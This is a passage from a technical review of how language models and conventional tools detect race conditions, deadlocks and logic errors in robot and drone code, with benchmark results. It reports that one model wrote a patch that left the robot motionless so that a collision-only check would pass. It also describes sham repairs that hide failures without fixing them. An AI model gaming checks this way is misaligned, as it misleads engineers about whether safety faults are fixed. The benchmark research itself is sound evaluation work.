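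ROS 2 has a similar problem in versions whose executor runs callbacks in batches. Casini and colleagues explain that each batch runs timers first, then subscriptions, then services, but a callback that becomes ready too late for one batch waits for the next, whatever its priority. If a stop message arrives just after the executor has collected five callbacks that take 40 milliseconds each, the robot won't react for at least 200 milliseconds, long enough to travel 20 centimetres at one metre per second.

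### How a service call can lock up a node

A ROS 2 node can also use a multithreaded executor, and its developer can then assign callbacks to groups. Callbacks in a mutually exclusive group run one at a time, while those in a reentrant group may overlap, even with another run of the same callback. If the developer assigns no groups, all the node's callbacks share one mutually exclusive group.

This default protects the node's data, but it makes blocking service calls dangerous. A service call sends a request to another node, which sends back a reply. A deadlock can then develop as follows:

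1. A timer callback sends a request and waits for the reply.
2. The reply arrives, and the executor needs to run a second callback to process it.
3. The second callback is in the same group as the timer callback, which is still running, so the executor holds it back.
4. The timer callback goes on waiting for the second callback, and neither ever finishes.

Chen and colleagues found this deadlock in MAVROS, which connects ROS to drone autopilots. Adding threads doesn't help while both callbacks are in one group, and putting them in separate groups doesn't help if the executor's only thread is stuck waiting. Developers fixed two of the four such faults in the collection by making both changes. But callbacks that can overlap may access the node's data at the same time, so fixing the deadlock may introduce a data race.

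To notice the deadlock, a reviewer has to read the callback together with the code that assigns callback groups and the code that chooses the executor. When the default group is used, no code assigns a group, so the reviewer has to notice a missing line. A model that sees only the lines changed in an update has little chance of noticing it.

Some timing faults in robots involve no shared memory. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that earlier researchers found in the self-driving software Autoware.Auto. If the component that receives a command to stop and reverse processes the reverse message first, the car may try to reverse at high speed, even though both messages are correct and no data race occurs.

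### What race detectors can find

Lockset analysis looks for a lock that protects a variable every time the program uses it. Suppose the program holds locks A and B when it first uses `target_speed`, only A the second time, and only B the third. The analyser keeps only the locks common to all uses so far, so the set starts as A and B, shrinks to just A, and is then empty. An empty set triggers a warning. The warning can be a false alarm, because a variable that the program writes only before it starts other threads may need no lock.

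Happens-before detection looks at the order the program enforces between events. Paznikov, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection*, build this order from three rules. Events in one thread follow each other in sequence, releasing a lock comes before the next time any thread takes it, and creating a thread comes before that thread's first event. These links can form chains, and if no chain connects two accesses, they count as unsynchronised and can form a data race.

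ThreadSanitizer, another of the Clang compiler's sanitizers, compares each memory access with its record of earlier ones while the program runs. Like the other sanitizers, it reports only faults in the executions it monitors. It can miss some of those too, because it keeps only a short history of accesses to each memory location.

ThreadSanitizer can also miss a race because of the order in which threads run. Suppose one thread changes `speed_limit` without a lock, then takes the log file's lock to record the change. The control loop takes the same lock to write its own message, then reads `speed_limit` after releasing it. If the first thread gets the lock first, the lock orders the write before the read, and ThreadSanitizer reports nothing. If the control loop gets it first, nothing orders the two accesses, and the tool can report the race. A lockset analyser would warn in both cases, since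 neither thread holds a lock when it accesses `speed_limit`.

ThreadSanitizer typically makes a program 5 to 15 times slower. A control loop that normally takes three milliseconds of its ten-millisecond cycle would take 15 to 45 milliseconds, so a team would probably have to test it in a slowed-down simulation. Paznikov and colleagues made some applications run up to 1.91 times as fast under ThreadSanitizer by removing checks on memory accesses that can't race.

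Static race checkers don't depend on which order happens to occur. Bora, Das and colleagues (2019), in *LLOV*, present one for OpenMP, a system for marking loops whose passes the computer should divide among threads. Their tool, also called LLOV, can analyse loops like this one:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
    for (int j = 1; j < n; j++)
        b[i][j] = b[i][j-1];
```

Suppose a loop sets each element of a two-dimensional array to the value of its left neighbour. Threads can safely divide up the rows, because no row depends on another. If they divide up the columns, one thread may read an element while another is writing it. LLOV describes the array positions with formulas in the loop indices `i` and `j`, then checks whether loop iterations that can run at the same time depend on each other. The result holds for any array size and any number of threads.

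Bora and colleagues tested LLOV on 116 small programs from DataRaceBench, a public collection of OpenMP code with and without races. LLOV could analyse 91 of them. It found 48 races and proved 36 programs free of races, but raised five false alarms and missed two races. Both missed races were between regions that LLOV analyses separately, so its proofs only rule out races within each region.

ThreadSanitizer found 57 of the 59 races in the whole collection, but it also reported races in 55 of the 57 correct kernels, probably because it didn't recognise OpenMP's own synchronisation. A ROS 2 team could get the same kind of false reports when using libraries compiled without the tool's checks.

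LLOV could check a loop over laser readings in a robot, but not the button thread in `drive`, because it doesn't support ordinary threads, or even OpenMP's locks or tasks. Model checkers such as UPPAAL can explore the orders in which ROS 2 callbacks might run, if someone builds a model of them.

### Models on short programs

The first well-known test of language models on this task, *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical value. It tested whether four models could tell if programs from DataRaceBench contained a data race. GPT-4 did best, finding 78 of 100 races with its most effective prompt. Intel Inspector, a conventional tool that runs the program, found 88 of 99 but raised more false alarms. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost equal, at 0.757 for GPT-4 and 0.762 for Intel Inspector.

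When GPT-4 also had to identify the variables involved, it got only 14 of the 100 right, so most of its correct answers in the first test may have come from a general impression that the code looked suspicious. A programmer can do little with a race warning that doesn't identify the variables. The wording of the request also affected detection, as GPT-3.5 found 66 races when asked only for a verdict but 35 when also asked for details.

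### Models on embedded code

The published test most relevant to robot builders concerns interrupts in C. In *Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems*, He, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for the kind of fault that erased the stop request in `flags`. They used small test programs and 18 programs derived from real embedded systems, including brake-by-wire controllers, in which software connects the pedal to the brakes.

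The CLOVER system first uses static analysis to list the variables that the main program shares with interrupt handlers, keeping those whose reads and writes could form a dangerous pattern. It then extracts only the functions involved and marks each read and write. One model call looks for violations, and another checks whether the program could reach them.

The table compares the number of faults found by CLOVER, two static analysers, and the same model using a simpler method designed for data races.

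| Method | Small programs (56 faults) | Real programs (159 faults) | Brake-by-wire programs (34 of the 159) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 44 | 26 | 3 |
| intAtom (static analyser) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| CPA4AV (static analyser) | 26 | 67 | 6 |
| CLOVER, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 125 | 27 |

The model alone found 79 per cent of the faults in the small programs, which averaged 57 lines, but only 16 per cent in the real ones, which averaged 565. It got credit even when it named only some of the operations in a fault, so strict scoring doesn't explain the drop. The simpler method doesn't explain it either, because CLOVER found only 21 of the 159 faults when He, Su and colleagues kept its instructions but removed the extraction step.

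In one section of brake code, three handlers use the same variable. The model on its own confused that variable with a similarly named one and missed all four faults in the section, which CLOVER found.

These results make a good case for combining models with static analysis, but 34 missed faults out of 159 is a poor basis for declaring brake code safe. The choice of model matters more than the paper suggests. Across all the benchmarks, CLOVER found 90.6 per cent of the faults with OpenAI's o1 and 76.5 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, so the weaker model missed about two and a half times as many. These models are all old now, and a current one would probably do much better alone on 565 lines, but nobody appears to have repeated the test.

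More recently, Li, Tian and colleagues used an AI agent to triage reports from a static analyser. They ran the analyser on four operating systems written in Rust, a language that prevents most data races but not deadlocks. The agent then searched the source code and rated its confidence in each report. It gave high confidence to 25 of the 26 reports that were real and to about four false alarms.

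That result is impressive, but an engineer who read only the high-confidence reports would have missed one real deadlock. Someone also has to label the locks and interrupt handlers in the source by hand first, and the analyser can't check unlabelled handlers.

### Confirming a race after a crash

Models can also help diagnose a race after it causes a crash. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a race in the Linux code that combines several network connections into one. The code copies a data packet for every connection except the last, which gets the original. If the list of connections changes while the code is running, it can misidentify the last one and free the same memory twice. Fuzzing with a language model's help produced a crash that the researchers could not reliably repeat. An agent then read the crash report, identified a race as a possible cause, and wrote a program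 that confirmed it.

This was a hard diagnosis, and a robotics team with an unexplained crash in its logs might well benefit from similar help. But the agent had evidence that something was wrong, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have. Timing faults remain difficult even when they are already known. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced more than half of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, but race conditions were among the hardest to reproduce, and the developers' descriptions of the fixes gave the agents important clues.

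*CIR+CVN* (2026) instead has a language model describe a program's threads, locks and shared data, and uses a conventional checker to explore how the threads can interleave.

### Writing and repairing concurrent code

Studies of models that write or repair code provide only indirect evidence about review. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write multithreaded Java programs, then used a model checker to explore, within set limits, the possible orders in which the threads' operations could run. Ordinary tests can't do this systematically, so programs with races or deadlocks may pass them. A team that asks a model to review code written by another model should therefore not treat passing tests as evidence that the timing is right.

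Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, tested repairs, also in Java. Their tool cut the text given to the model by more than 90 per cent, keeping the code that might be involved in the fault. This raised repair accuracy by 14 per cent. In CLOVER's results, the model also did much better after software had selected the relevant code.

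### What a fair test would contain

No published study appears to have measured how many race conditions, deadlocks or missed deadlines a current model finds in ROS 2 code that contains no warning of them. The faults that Chen and colleagues collected from real ROS projects would be a good start, since 12 involved synchronisation and four involved callback scheduling. Researchers could give a model each project as it was before the repair, including the files that set the executor. They should mix in repaired versions to measure false alarms, and they should not tell the model to look for timing faults.

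A finding should count as a detection only if the model names the operations involved and an order of execution that causes the failure. Researchers could then force that order in a test by adding delays. They should also run ThreadSanitizer on the same code and ask human reviewers to examine it.

Sixteen faults would be too few, because a reviewer that misses one fault in ten would still find all 16 about 19 per cent of the time. The projects are also public, so the repairs may be in a model's training data. The test would need many newer faults, and some from microcontroller code, where interrupts are common and ROS 2 often isn't used.

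### Designing races out

A team can also write its software so that fewer execution orders are possible. Teper and colleagues do this with Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating the parts of a program. Their tool extracts the nodes, callbacks and connections from a ROS 2 application and generates a program that runs the original callbacks in a fixed order.

Lingua Franca gives each event a logical time, which doesn't depend on how long the code takes to run. Suppose node A sends data to B and C, which both pass their results to D. If every connection adds one millisecond of logical time, both results reach D at the same logical time, two milliseconds after A sent the data. D then processes them in a fixed order, even if C's result physically arrives first. When Teper and colleagues gave B and C random running times, D processed B's result first in 49 per cent of cycles with ordinary ROS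 2 and in every cycle with Lingua Franca.

They also tested the method on a synthetic benchmark that imitates a self-driving system with 24 nodes. One planning node receives data on six topics, so there are 15 pairs of callbacks to compare. Over 20 runs of ordinary ROS 2, the order of 12 pairs varied noticeably, and three pairs almost completely reversed, so the planner had different information in each run. With Lingua Franca, the order never changed.

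Responses are usually slower with Lingua Franca. In ordinary ROS 2, the average delay from laser scan to control command, after the first five seconds, ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds between runs. With Lingua Franca, it was always about 101 milliseconds. The longest delays were almost the same in both, at about 102 milliseconds, so the change makes little difference to a robot designed for the worst case, though a team that relied on the average would notice it.

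The method also excludes some common designs. It doesn't allow blocking service calls, multiple publishers on one topic, or nodes and connections that change while the robot runs. The converter doesn't yet handle actions, which ROS 2 uses for long tasks such as driving to a destination. A fixed order of callbacks also doesn't protect data that a callback shares with an interrupt handler or with a thread it has started.

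A fixed order can still be wrong. If D should process C's result first but the order puts it later, D will make the same mistake in every cycle, so a single test can reveal it. In ordinary ROS 2, the same test would pass about half the time. Teams that keep ordinary ROS 2 can still use part of the method. The converter rejects code with blocking service calls or several publishers on one topic and reports where they are. A static analyser could flag both in every change without a language model.

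## Logic errors: whether models know what the robot should do

Tools that find overflows and data races check rules that apply to every C or C++ program. A logic error breaks a rule specific to one robot, often one that nobody has written down. C allows `drive` to compare millimetres with a figure in metres, so a compiler, sanitizer or general-purpose static analyser has no rule that would flag this.

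Sometimes every line of code is correct and the error is a missing check. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in libvirt, a C library for managing virtual machines, that sets how long to wait for a virtual machine's reply. The function correctly checks its arguments, finds the connection, passes on the request and handles errors. But it lacks the one-line check that comparable functions use to block users with read-only access, so such a user can set the wait to zero, which can disrupt the service.

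An analyser that searches for bad patterns can't detect a missing line. Tracing untrusted data to a dangerous operation doesn't help either, because changing a timeout is dangerous only under libvirt's own rules. Engineers can add such rules to an analyser by hand, and researchers have built special tools for a few kinds of robot fault. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) cites some that check for mismatched physical units or wrong reference frames. A tool like that could catch the scanner comparison, but only if someone had specified that the scanner reports millimetres.

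A language model might work out the rule for itself. This is hard to test, because the researchers also need a way to decide what the robot should have done.

### Deciding whether a robot behaved correctly

An oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour observed in a test was correct. A sanitizer can serve as the oracle for memory errors in almost any program, but for logic errors, somebody has to specify what this robot should do in this situation.

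In general software, the person who fixes a bug often adds a test for it, which researchers can use as an oracle, but robot projects seldom include one. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) cites a collection of faults from the first version of ROS in which only 15 of 156 run-time faults came with a test that exercises them. Tuzikov also tried one such test from a ROS 2 project, and it passed on both the faulty and the fixed code.

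Physical motion is also hard to test because two runs of the same simulation differ slightly and a robot can reach its goal by many acceptable paths. An oracle therefore has to set limits, for example on collisions or on the final distance from the goal, but a robot can stay within a limit for the wrong reason. Ten of the first 15 tasks in Tuzikov's benchmark required only that the robot not collide with anything, so a patch that left the robot motionless passed. A language model later wrote the same kind of patch unprompted. Tuzikov then added checks that the robot still does what it could do before the patch.

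### A search of two drone autopilots

*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the published work closest to a review of robot code for logic errors. It describes Impossible Mission Finder (IMF), which searched the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots. IMF starts from the commands that an operator's ground station sends to a drone using the MAVLink protocol. These commands can, for example, upload a route, mark a no-fly zone or pause a flight.

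Ordinary static analysis traces the data from each command and collects the relevant code. GPT-5.4 reads these extracts, can look up other files, and proposes a flaw together with the misbehaviour it should cause. Another agent writes a test and runs it in a flight simulator. A third, using a smaller model, reads the flight log and decides whether the predicted misbehaviour occurred, so each hypothesis provides the criterion for judging its own test.

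| Stage | Hypotheses remaining | Removed at this stage |
|---|---:|---|
| Proposed by the model | 428 | |
| Testable in simulation | 193 | 235 that needed hardware such as cameras or winches |
| Reported after log analysis | 147 | 46 that the log analyser rejected |
| Confirmed by two experts | 107 | 40 false alarms |
| Distinct flaws | 105 | 2 duplicates |

About 73 per cent of the reports were correct, which is a good result for faults that no sanitizer can confirm. Each report came with a flight log, so the experts could check what the drone had done. Some false alarms came from misreading the protocol, such as treating a special value as invalid. In others, the model missed a check elsewhere in the code or combined two steps that can't happen in the same flight mode. The log analyser also flagged some normal delays as failures.

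More than half of the flaws, 57, involved how command inputs were handled. ArduPilot, for instance, accepts a negative number of repetitions for a servo movement and can treat it as a very large number, so the servo keeps moving back and forth. An engineer who knew the permitted range could have written an ordinary check to catch this. Another 29 flaws left different parts of the autopilot with inconsistent information, and in eight, a safeguard such as a no-fly zone didn't work properly.

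The remaining 11 flaws departed from the MAVLink specification, much as `drive` departs from the scanner's manual. For example, one MAVLink command makes a drone circle for a set time, and one of its fields controls how the drone rejoins its route afterwards. PX4 also reads that field as a heading, so the drone may not leave the circle until it points in a direction that nobody requested. The code looks reasonable until a reviewer compares it with the specification. These flaws are evidence that a model can help with that comparison, at least for a public and widely used protocol, though the comparison may be harder with a scanner manual that few people have read.

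### A waypoint the drone never reaches

One of the PX4 flaws involves the home position, which serves as the reference for altitudes in a mission. In simplified form, the code does this:

```c
/* runs when the mission changes or a waypoint is reached */
target_altitude = item.altitude + home.altitude;

/* runs in every cycle */
float wanted = item.altitude + home.altitude;
if (fabsf(wanted - position.altitude) < tolerance)
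    waypoint_reached = true;
```

Suppose home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home. The drone flies towards an altitude of 150 metres. On the way, the operator changes the home altitude to 120 metres. The lower part of the code now checks for the drone at 170 metres, but the upper part hasn't run again, so the drone still flies to 150. It arrives 20 metres too low to count as reaching the waypoint, and the mission never moves on.

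Both calculations are correct. The error is that the program doesn't repeat one of them when the home altitude changes, and a reviewer can notice this only by comparing when each part runs. The program doesn't crash, and the drone stays near a waypoint, which drones often do anyway.

IMF also found a race condition in PX4's pause command. One module records the pause and switches the displayed mode to Hold, but the module that steers the drone can keep steering towards the next waypoint. An operator who pauses the flight to avoid an obstacle can therefore see Hold on the display while the drone is still flying towards the obstacle.

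In another case, two actions that are each sensible can undo each other. When a drone strays into a no-fly zone, PX4 pushes it back out. In a narrow corridor between two zones, that push can carry the drone into the zone behind it. PX4 then pushes it the other way, and the drone may go back and forth until the operator takes over. A reviewer who checked only the rule for leaving a zone would probably approve the code.

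### How much code the model should see

Before building IMF, Liang and colleagues tested four models on the home-altitude flaw, three times each. GPT-5.4 found the flaw every time when it received a prepared extract with the relevant code, and the smaller models sometimes noticed part of the problem. When the models received the complete navigation and mission files instead, none found the flaw in any trial. They reported simpler problems such as integer overflow.

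The trial tested a single flaw, and the people who prepared the extract already knew what it was. Choosing those few functions out of millions of lines is a large part of finding the flaw. The trial shows that GPT-5.4 could recognise the inconsistency once someone had put the relevant functions side by side, so a team that pastes whole files into a chatbot can't count on the same result.

IMF's static analysis has to select the extracts without knowing the flaw. When given groups of commands from PX4, the model proposed 28 flaws with the extracts and 17 without them. For ArduPilot, it proposed 23 with them and 22 without. PX4's modules exchange data through named topics, so a model that reads one file at a time tends to stop following the data when a message leaves the file. ArduPilot uses direct function calls, which are easier to follow. The comparison counted proposed flaws, not confirmed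 ones, but it suggests that extracts would help most in ROS 2 projects, where nodes also communicate through topics.

Models do well when given these connections. Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, gave nine models from 2025 a list of the nodes, topics and services in a running ROS 2 system and asked factual questions about it. Only 300 of 11,070 answers were wrong. All but three of the wrong answers concerned whether two nodes exchange messages, and 249 of them came from the largest system, which had 40 nodes. The models saw no code, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find faults. Still, a reviewer who is wrong about which nodes exchange messages will also misjudge what happens when a message is late or has the wrong unit.

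Antaeus, a system by Armillotta and colleagues, gives a model one function, the functions it calls directly, the definitions of its constants, and a summary of what the program is for and whom it should trust. It leaves out the rest of the project because more code would dilute the model's attention. The model then lists the conditions that must hold for each sensitive operation to be safe. Antaeus discards a report of a missing check if similar functions in the project also lack that check.

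That last step prevents many false alarms, but it treats common practice as correct. If every routine in a robot's code compared the scanner's reading in millimetres with a figure in metres, the mistake would look normal.

Giving a model more code can also make its review worse. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) describes a case where a model stopped reporting a valid problem after it received additional related code. In other cases, its comments became less specific. This is a reason to run several narrow reviews, each with a different extract of the code, instead of one review of all the code.

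### Why IMF has no miss rate

IMF found 105 flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed because there is no complete list of the logic errors in PX4 and ArduPilot. The search covered only commands and missions. It left out sensor drivers and the low-level controllers that keep a drone stable, which are the parts most like a robot arm's control loop.

IMF may also have discarded some real flaws. It set aside 235 hypotheses that a simulator couldn't confirm or rule out. The 46 that the log analyser rejected may also include real flaws, since the experts checked only what it reported.

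In a separate test, the log analyser missed the flaw in six of 25 logs that showed a known one. It also raised three false alarms on 25 normal logs. But IMF had already confirmed these flaws, so the log analyser had reported each of them before. It probably misses a larger share of new flaws.

Without the hypothesis, the log analyser still found 18 of the 25 but raised 11 false alarms. An older detector, trained on features such as speed and acceleration, found only four and raised 15 false alarms. Detecting unusual motion is therefore a poor substitute for specifying what should have happened.

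The team ran Antaeus on 35 C and C++ projects with known security flaws like the one in libvirt. It found 20 of the flaws and missed 15 with Claude Opus 4.7, and found 14 with GPT-5.4. Both results were substantially better than when models read single functions or explored the projects freely. None of the projects was robot software, and a missing permission check differs from a wrong unit or a stale altitude. The miss rate is still a useful warning, because these flaws were important enough for someone to find and publish.

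### Quiet faults

Deliberately adding faults to correct code is one way to know how many it contains. Dan's benchmark, RoboDX, adds one or two small faults to correct navigation code for a simulated robot with two driven wheels. An AI agent receives the faulty code and a report of the symptoms, and has to repair the code. The repair counts as successful if the robot then completes 21 simulated missions that the agent never saw and passes some further tests.

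In one task, a fault makes the robot steer back towards its route ten times more weakly than it should. The other fault removes a speed cap. In simplified form, the correct code for the speed looks like this:

```c
v = fmin(v_max, gain * distance);   /* the fault removes this cap */
v = v * turn_factor;                /* below 1 while turning */
v = fmin(v_max, v);                 /* final limit */
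```

Suppose the maximum speed is 0.6 metres per second, a distant waypoint gives `gain * distance` a value of 3, and `turn_factor` is 0.2. With the upper cap, the speed is 0.6 times 0.2, or 0.12 metres per second. Without it, the speed is 3 times 0.2, or 0.6, so the robot takes the turn at full speed. The last line still keeps it from exceeding the maximum. A reviewer who sees two limits in three lines might suggest deleting the upper one as redundant.

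With correct steering, the robot turns so quickly that the missing cap doesn't matter, and it completes all 21 missions. Weak steering alone makes it fail six. With both faults, it fails 16, because it turns slowly at full speed and swings wide of its route. Dan calls the missing cap a quiet fault, meaning it doesn't make any hidden mission fail without the other fault.

Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the steering and left the cap out, and the benchmark accepted the repair. The same thing happened often in the main set of 50 tasks with two faults:

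| Model | Accepted repairs (of 50) | Accepted repairs that removed both faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 26 |
| GPT 6.1 | 49 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 17 |

The last column doesn't rank the models reliably, because any change to a faulty number counts as removing the fault, even if the new number isn't the original one. If only exact restorations count, Opus has 14, GPT 6.1 has 11 and Sonnet has 10.

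Opus's accepted repairs left 32 faults in place, all of them quiet. Eighteen were constants whose correct values aren't in the task's documentation, such as how strongly the compass should correct the robot's heading. It would be unfair to call these failures of reasoning, because a human reviewer couldn't tell that the values were wrong either, unless they knew the robot or calculated the values themselves.

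When the documentation described the correct form of every quiet fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 accepted repairs, compared with 3 of 30 in the other tasks. The two groups also had different kinds of faults, so documentation may not explain the whole gap. In every task with a speed-cap fault, the documentation gave the robot's rated speed, yet none of the 38 accepted repairs across all models and tool settings restored the cap.

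The instructions may also have contributed, since they asked for minimal fixes. When Dan dropped that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 accepted repairs. But six of the seven additional successes only changed a sensor weight to another value that was wrong, or at least different from the original, and the number of exact restorations stayed at 14.

In another check, Opus worked on 20 of the tasks with a command line and could write its own scripts. It left a fault behind in 12 of them. Each time, the faulty line had appeared in its terminal output, but none of its later commands referred to that line. Opus may still have noticed these faults, since its job was to fix the symptoms, not to list everything suspicious. A human engineer with the same job might also stop once the robot drove properly. But a robot maker can't treat such a repair as a review of the surrounding code. Speed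 caps, timeouts and emergency stops often have no visible effect until something else fails, so faults in them can easily go unnoticed.

### Predicting what a fault would do

To recognise a logic error from the code, a reviewer usually has to imagine how the robot would move. Another of Dan's experiments suggests that models are bad at this. Four models received measurements from a faulty robot, without its code, and chose the cause from a list. Each was right in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also saw the simulator's output for each possible cause, each was right in 89 to 94.

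That second version requires little more than matching two sets of numbers, so the high scores are unsurprising. Only 14 to 18 per cent of the models' own predictions matched the simulator to within 10 per cent, and giving a model its own predictions brought no detectable improvement.

On the speed-cap task, Opus ran a test drive on a long straight, saw a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, and wrongly concluded that the cap was probably intact. The final limit produces the same top speed with or without the cap, so Opus would have needed a test with a sharp turn towards a distant waypoint to check the cap.

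The weakness may be smaller than the experiment suggests, because the instructions never mentioned that a robot could have two faults, and a reviewer would normally have the code. Either way, the remedy is easy for a team that already has a simulator. The team can let the model run it, as IMF does, and ask for a test with every suspected logic error.

### Repairing real navigation code

Tuzikov's RoboBugBench contains 33 real defects in one version of Nav2. The known repairs are small, with a median of 15 changed lines. A model receives the complete source files that need changing and a one-line summary of what went wrong, such as which checks failed and how far the robot ended up from its goal. It returns one patch. The benchmark compiles the patched code and runs each mission three times in a physics simulator, and all three runs must meet the requirements.

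Of the 33 defects, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired eight (24.2 per cent), Opus 5 repaired ten and Fable 5 repaired 12 (36.4 per cent). The differences are too small to rank the models. Nearly all the failed patches compiled and ran, but the robot still failed its mission. Patches succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts when the main requirement was that the program not crash, but in only 18 of 81 when the robot also had to behave correctly. The crash tasks may have been easier, but the gap is also consistent with models finding it harder to reason about how a robot will move than about whether a program will crash.

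Tuzikov also tested the oracle by writing 11 sham repairs, which hide the visible failure without fixing the defect, and the oracle accepted all of them.

One of them concerns the part of Nav2 that estimates where the robot is. If an operator sets one of its parameters to zero while the robot is running, the program divides by zero and crashes. The proper repair replaces the zero with a valid value. With the sham repair, the program reports that it has accepted the new setting but stores it in a variable that nothing reads. This prevents the crash, but it also makes the robot ignore valid changes. In the simulated missions, the robot moved the same way with either repair, so an oracle that checks only movement can't tell them apart.

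A stricter statistical comparison of the same runs rejected four of the 11 shams and none of five correct repairs. An even stricter setting rejected seven shams but also one correct repair. To catch the rest, the benchmark would have to record values inside the program. Reading the code might be easier, since a variable that the program writes but never reads is suspicious, and a simple static check can flag it. A review could therefore catch something here that a long series of simulated missions would not.

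Because the oracle can accept faulty patches, some of the models' reported successes may also be false. The oracle can reject correct patches too, since one that passes each run 90 per cent of the time has only a 73 per cent chance of passing three in a row. The true repair rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Opus 5.5 satisfied RoboDX on 98 of 100 tasks, while no model managed more than 12 of 33 on RoboBugBench. Part of the difference is that RoboDX used newer models. It would be natural to put the rest down to artificial faults being easier than real ones, but RoboDX also includes 97 real repairs from ArduPilot, Nav2 and tf2, a ROS library for converting between coordinate systems. Models did well on those too:

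| | RoboDX, injected faults | RoboDX, real faults | RoboBugBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learns about the failure | report of the symptoms | report of the symptoms | one-line summary of failed checks |
| Code it can read | whole project | whole project | only the files that need changing |
| Way of working | up to 25 rounds with tools | up to 25 rounds with tools | one reply, no tools |
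| Simulator | can run four practice missions | not the navigation simulator | none |
| What decides | 21 hidden missions and other tests | tests written for the original repair | missions, each run three times |
| Accepted repairs, by model | 73 to 99% | 76 to 91% | 24 to 36% |

Every model in the table had one official attempt per task, but a RoboDX agent could edit the code, test it, see that the robot still missed its waypoint, and try something else before submitting. A model in RoboBugBench had to get everything right in a single reply. An engineer would also do much worse without a compiler or a robot.

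The choice of faults also matters. RoboDX's real tasks come only from repairs that included a test, and those faults may be easier to describe and check than most. Many of RoboBugBench's defects have no such test. RoboDX's rates are more relevant to a team whose model can run the code, while RoboBugBench's are closer to what happens when someone pastes a few files into a chat window and asks for a fix.

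### From repairs to reviews

All of these repair tasks begin with a robot that has already malfunctioned, but a reviewer usually has no such clue. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations on bugs from general software. Three models repaired 57 to 59 per cent of the bugs when given a bug report, but only 17 to 26 per cent when given just the files to inspect and an instruction to fix whatever was wrong.

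Even then, the models knew which files to look at. In two complete projects with ten known bugs each, a model that had to review everything at once repaired none of them. When it reviewed a couple of files at a time, it repaired two bugs in one project and one in the other. Models often found other problems that they could demonstrate with a test, so the reviews were of some use. But those findings do little to help a robot maker who needs to know whether a particular dangerous fault is present.

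A model that fails to repair a bug may still be a good reviewer, because a reviewer only has to explain the problem. The sham repairs and the missing speed cap show that a successful repair can also make a model seem to understand more than it did.

With small changes, RoboDX could test reviewing more directly. Researchers could withhold the symptom report, mix in correct versions of the code, and ask the model to list every fault and describe a mission in which each would matter. Because they planted the faults, they could count every one the model missed, including those that cause no obvious symptoms. They would first have to give the model the intended values of the constants, and a team that wants its own code reviewed for logic errors should do the same.

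## False alarms, changing verdicts and errors that reviewers share

A model that finds nine in ten of the faults a team plants in its own code might still be of little use. If most of its reports are wrong, people will stop reading them, and if it misses the same faults as the other reviewers, it adds little safety.

### A hundred changes, ten of them faulty

Suppose a model reviews 100 changes to a robot's code, ten of which are faulty. It flags nine of the faulty changes, but also one in five of the 90 correct ones, which makes 18 false alarms. Someone then has to check 27 reports, two thirds of them wrong. Tencent's developers needed at least ten minutes to check each warning from an analyser. At ten minutes each, checking the 27 reports would take four and a half hours, including three hours spent on correct code.

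The proportion gets worse as the code gets better. If *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, *d* the share of faults the model finds and *a* the share of correct changes it wrongly reports, then the share of its reports that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If one change in ten is faulty, a third of the model's reports are right. If one in 100 is faulty, about 4 per cent are right, or 22 false alarms for every fault found. For half its reports to be right in the second case, the model would have to flag fewer than one correct change in 100.

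False alarms can also lead engineers to dismiss real faults. If a model reports nine out of ten faults, but an engineer who has read too many false alarms wrongly dismisses three of those nine reports, together they catch only six of the ten, even though the model's detection rate is still 90 per cent.

A model can avoid false alarms by commenting only when its confidence is high, but it may then miss nearly all defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of review agents on known defects, 78.0 per cent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it detected only 8.1 per cent of the defects, while the best agents detected about a third.

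### Objections to correct code

Jin and Chen (March 2026) reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models often reject correct programs. They gave five models short Python functions with written requirements and asked whether each function met its requirements. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a corrected version.

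On one set of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26.2 per cent of the correct ones when it only had to say yes or no, and 73.2 per cent when it also had to explain and fix them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2 to 36.0 per cent. The longer prompts reduced misses, from 2.4 per cent to none for GPT-4o. Perhaps asking for a fix biases the model towards reporting a fault.

The model claimed that the logic was wrong in nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. It invented a requirement in another 14 per cent, and few of the objections concerned style.

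Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November with six newer models. Under the original scoring method, the new models rejected 20.3 per cent of the correct programs when asked to explain and fix them, compared with 60.7 per cent in the first study.

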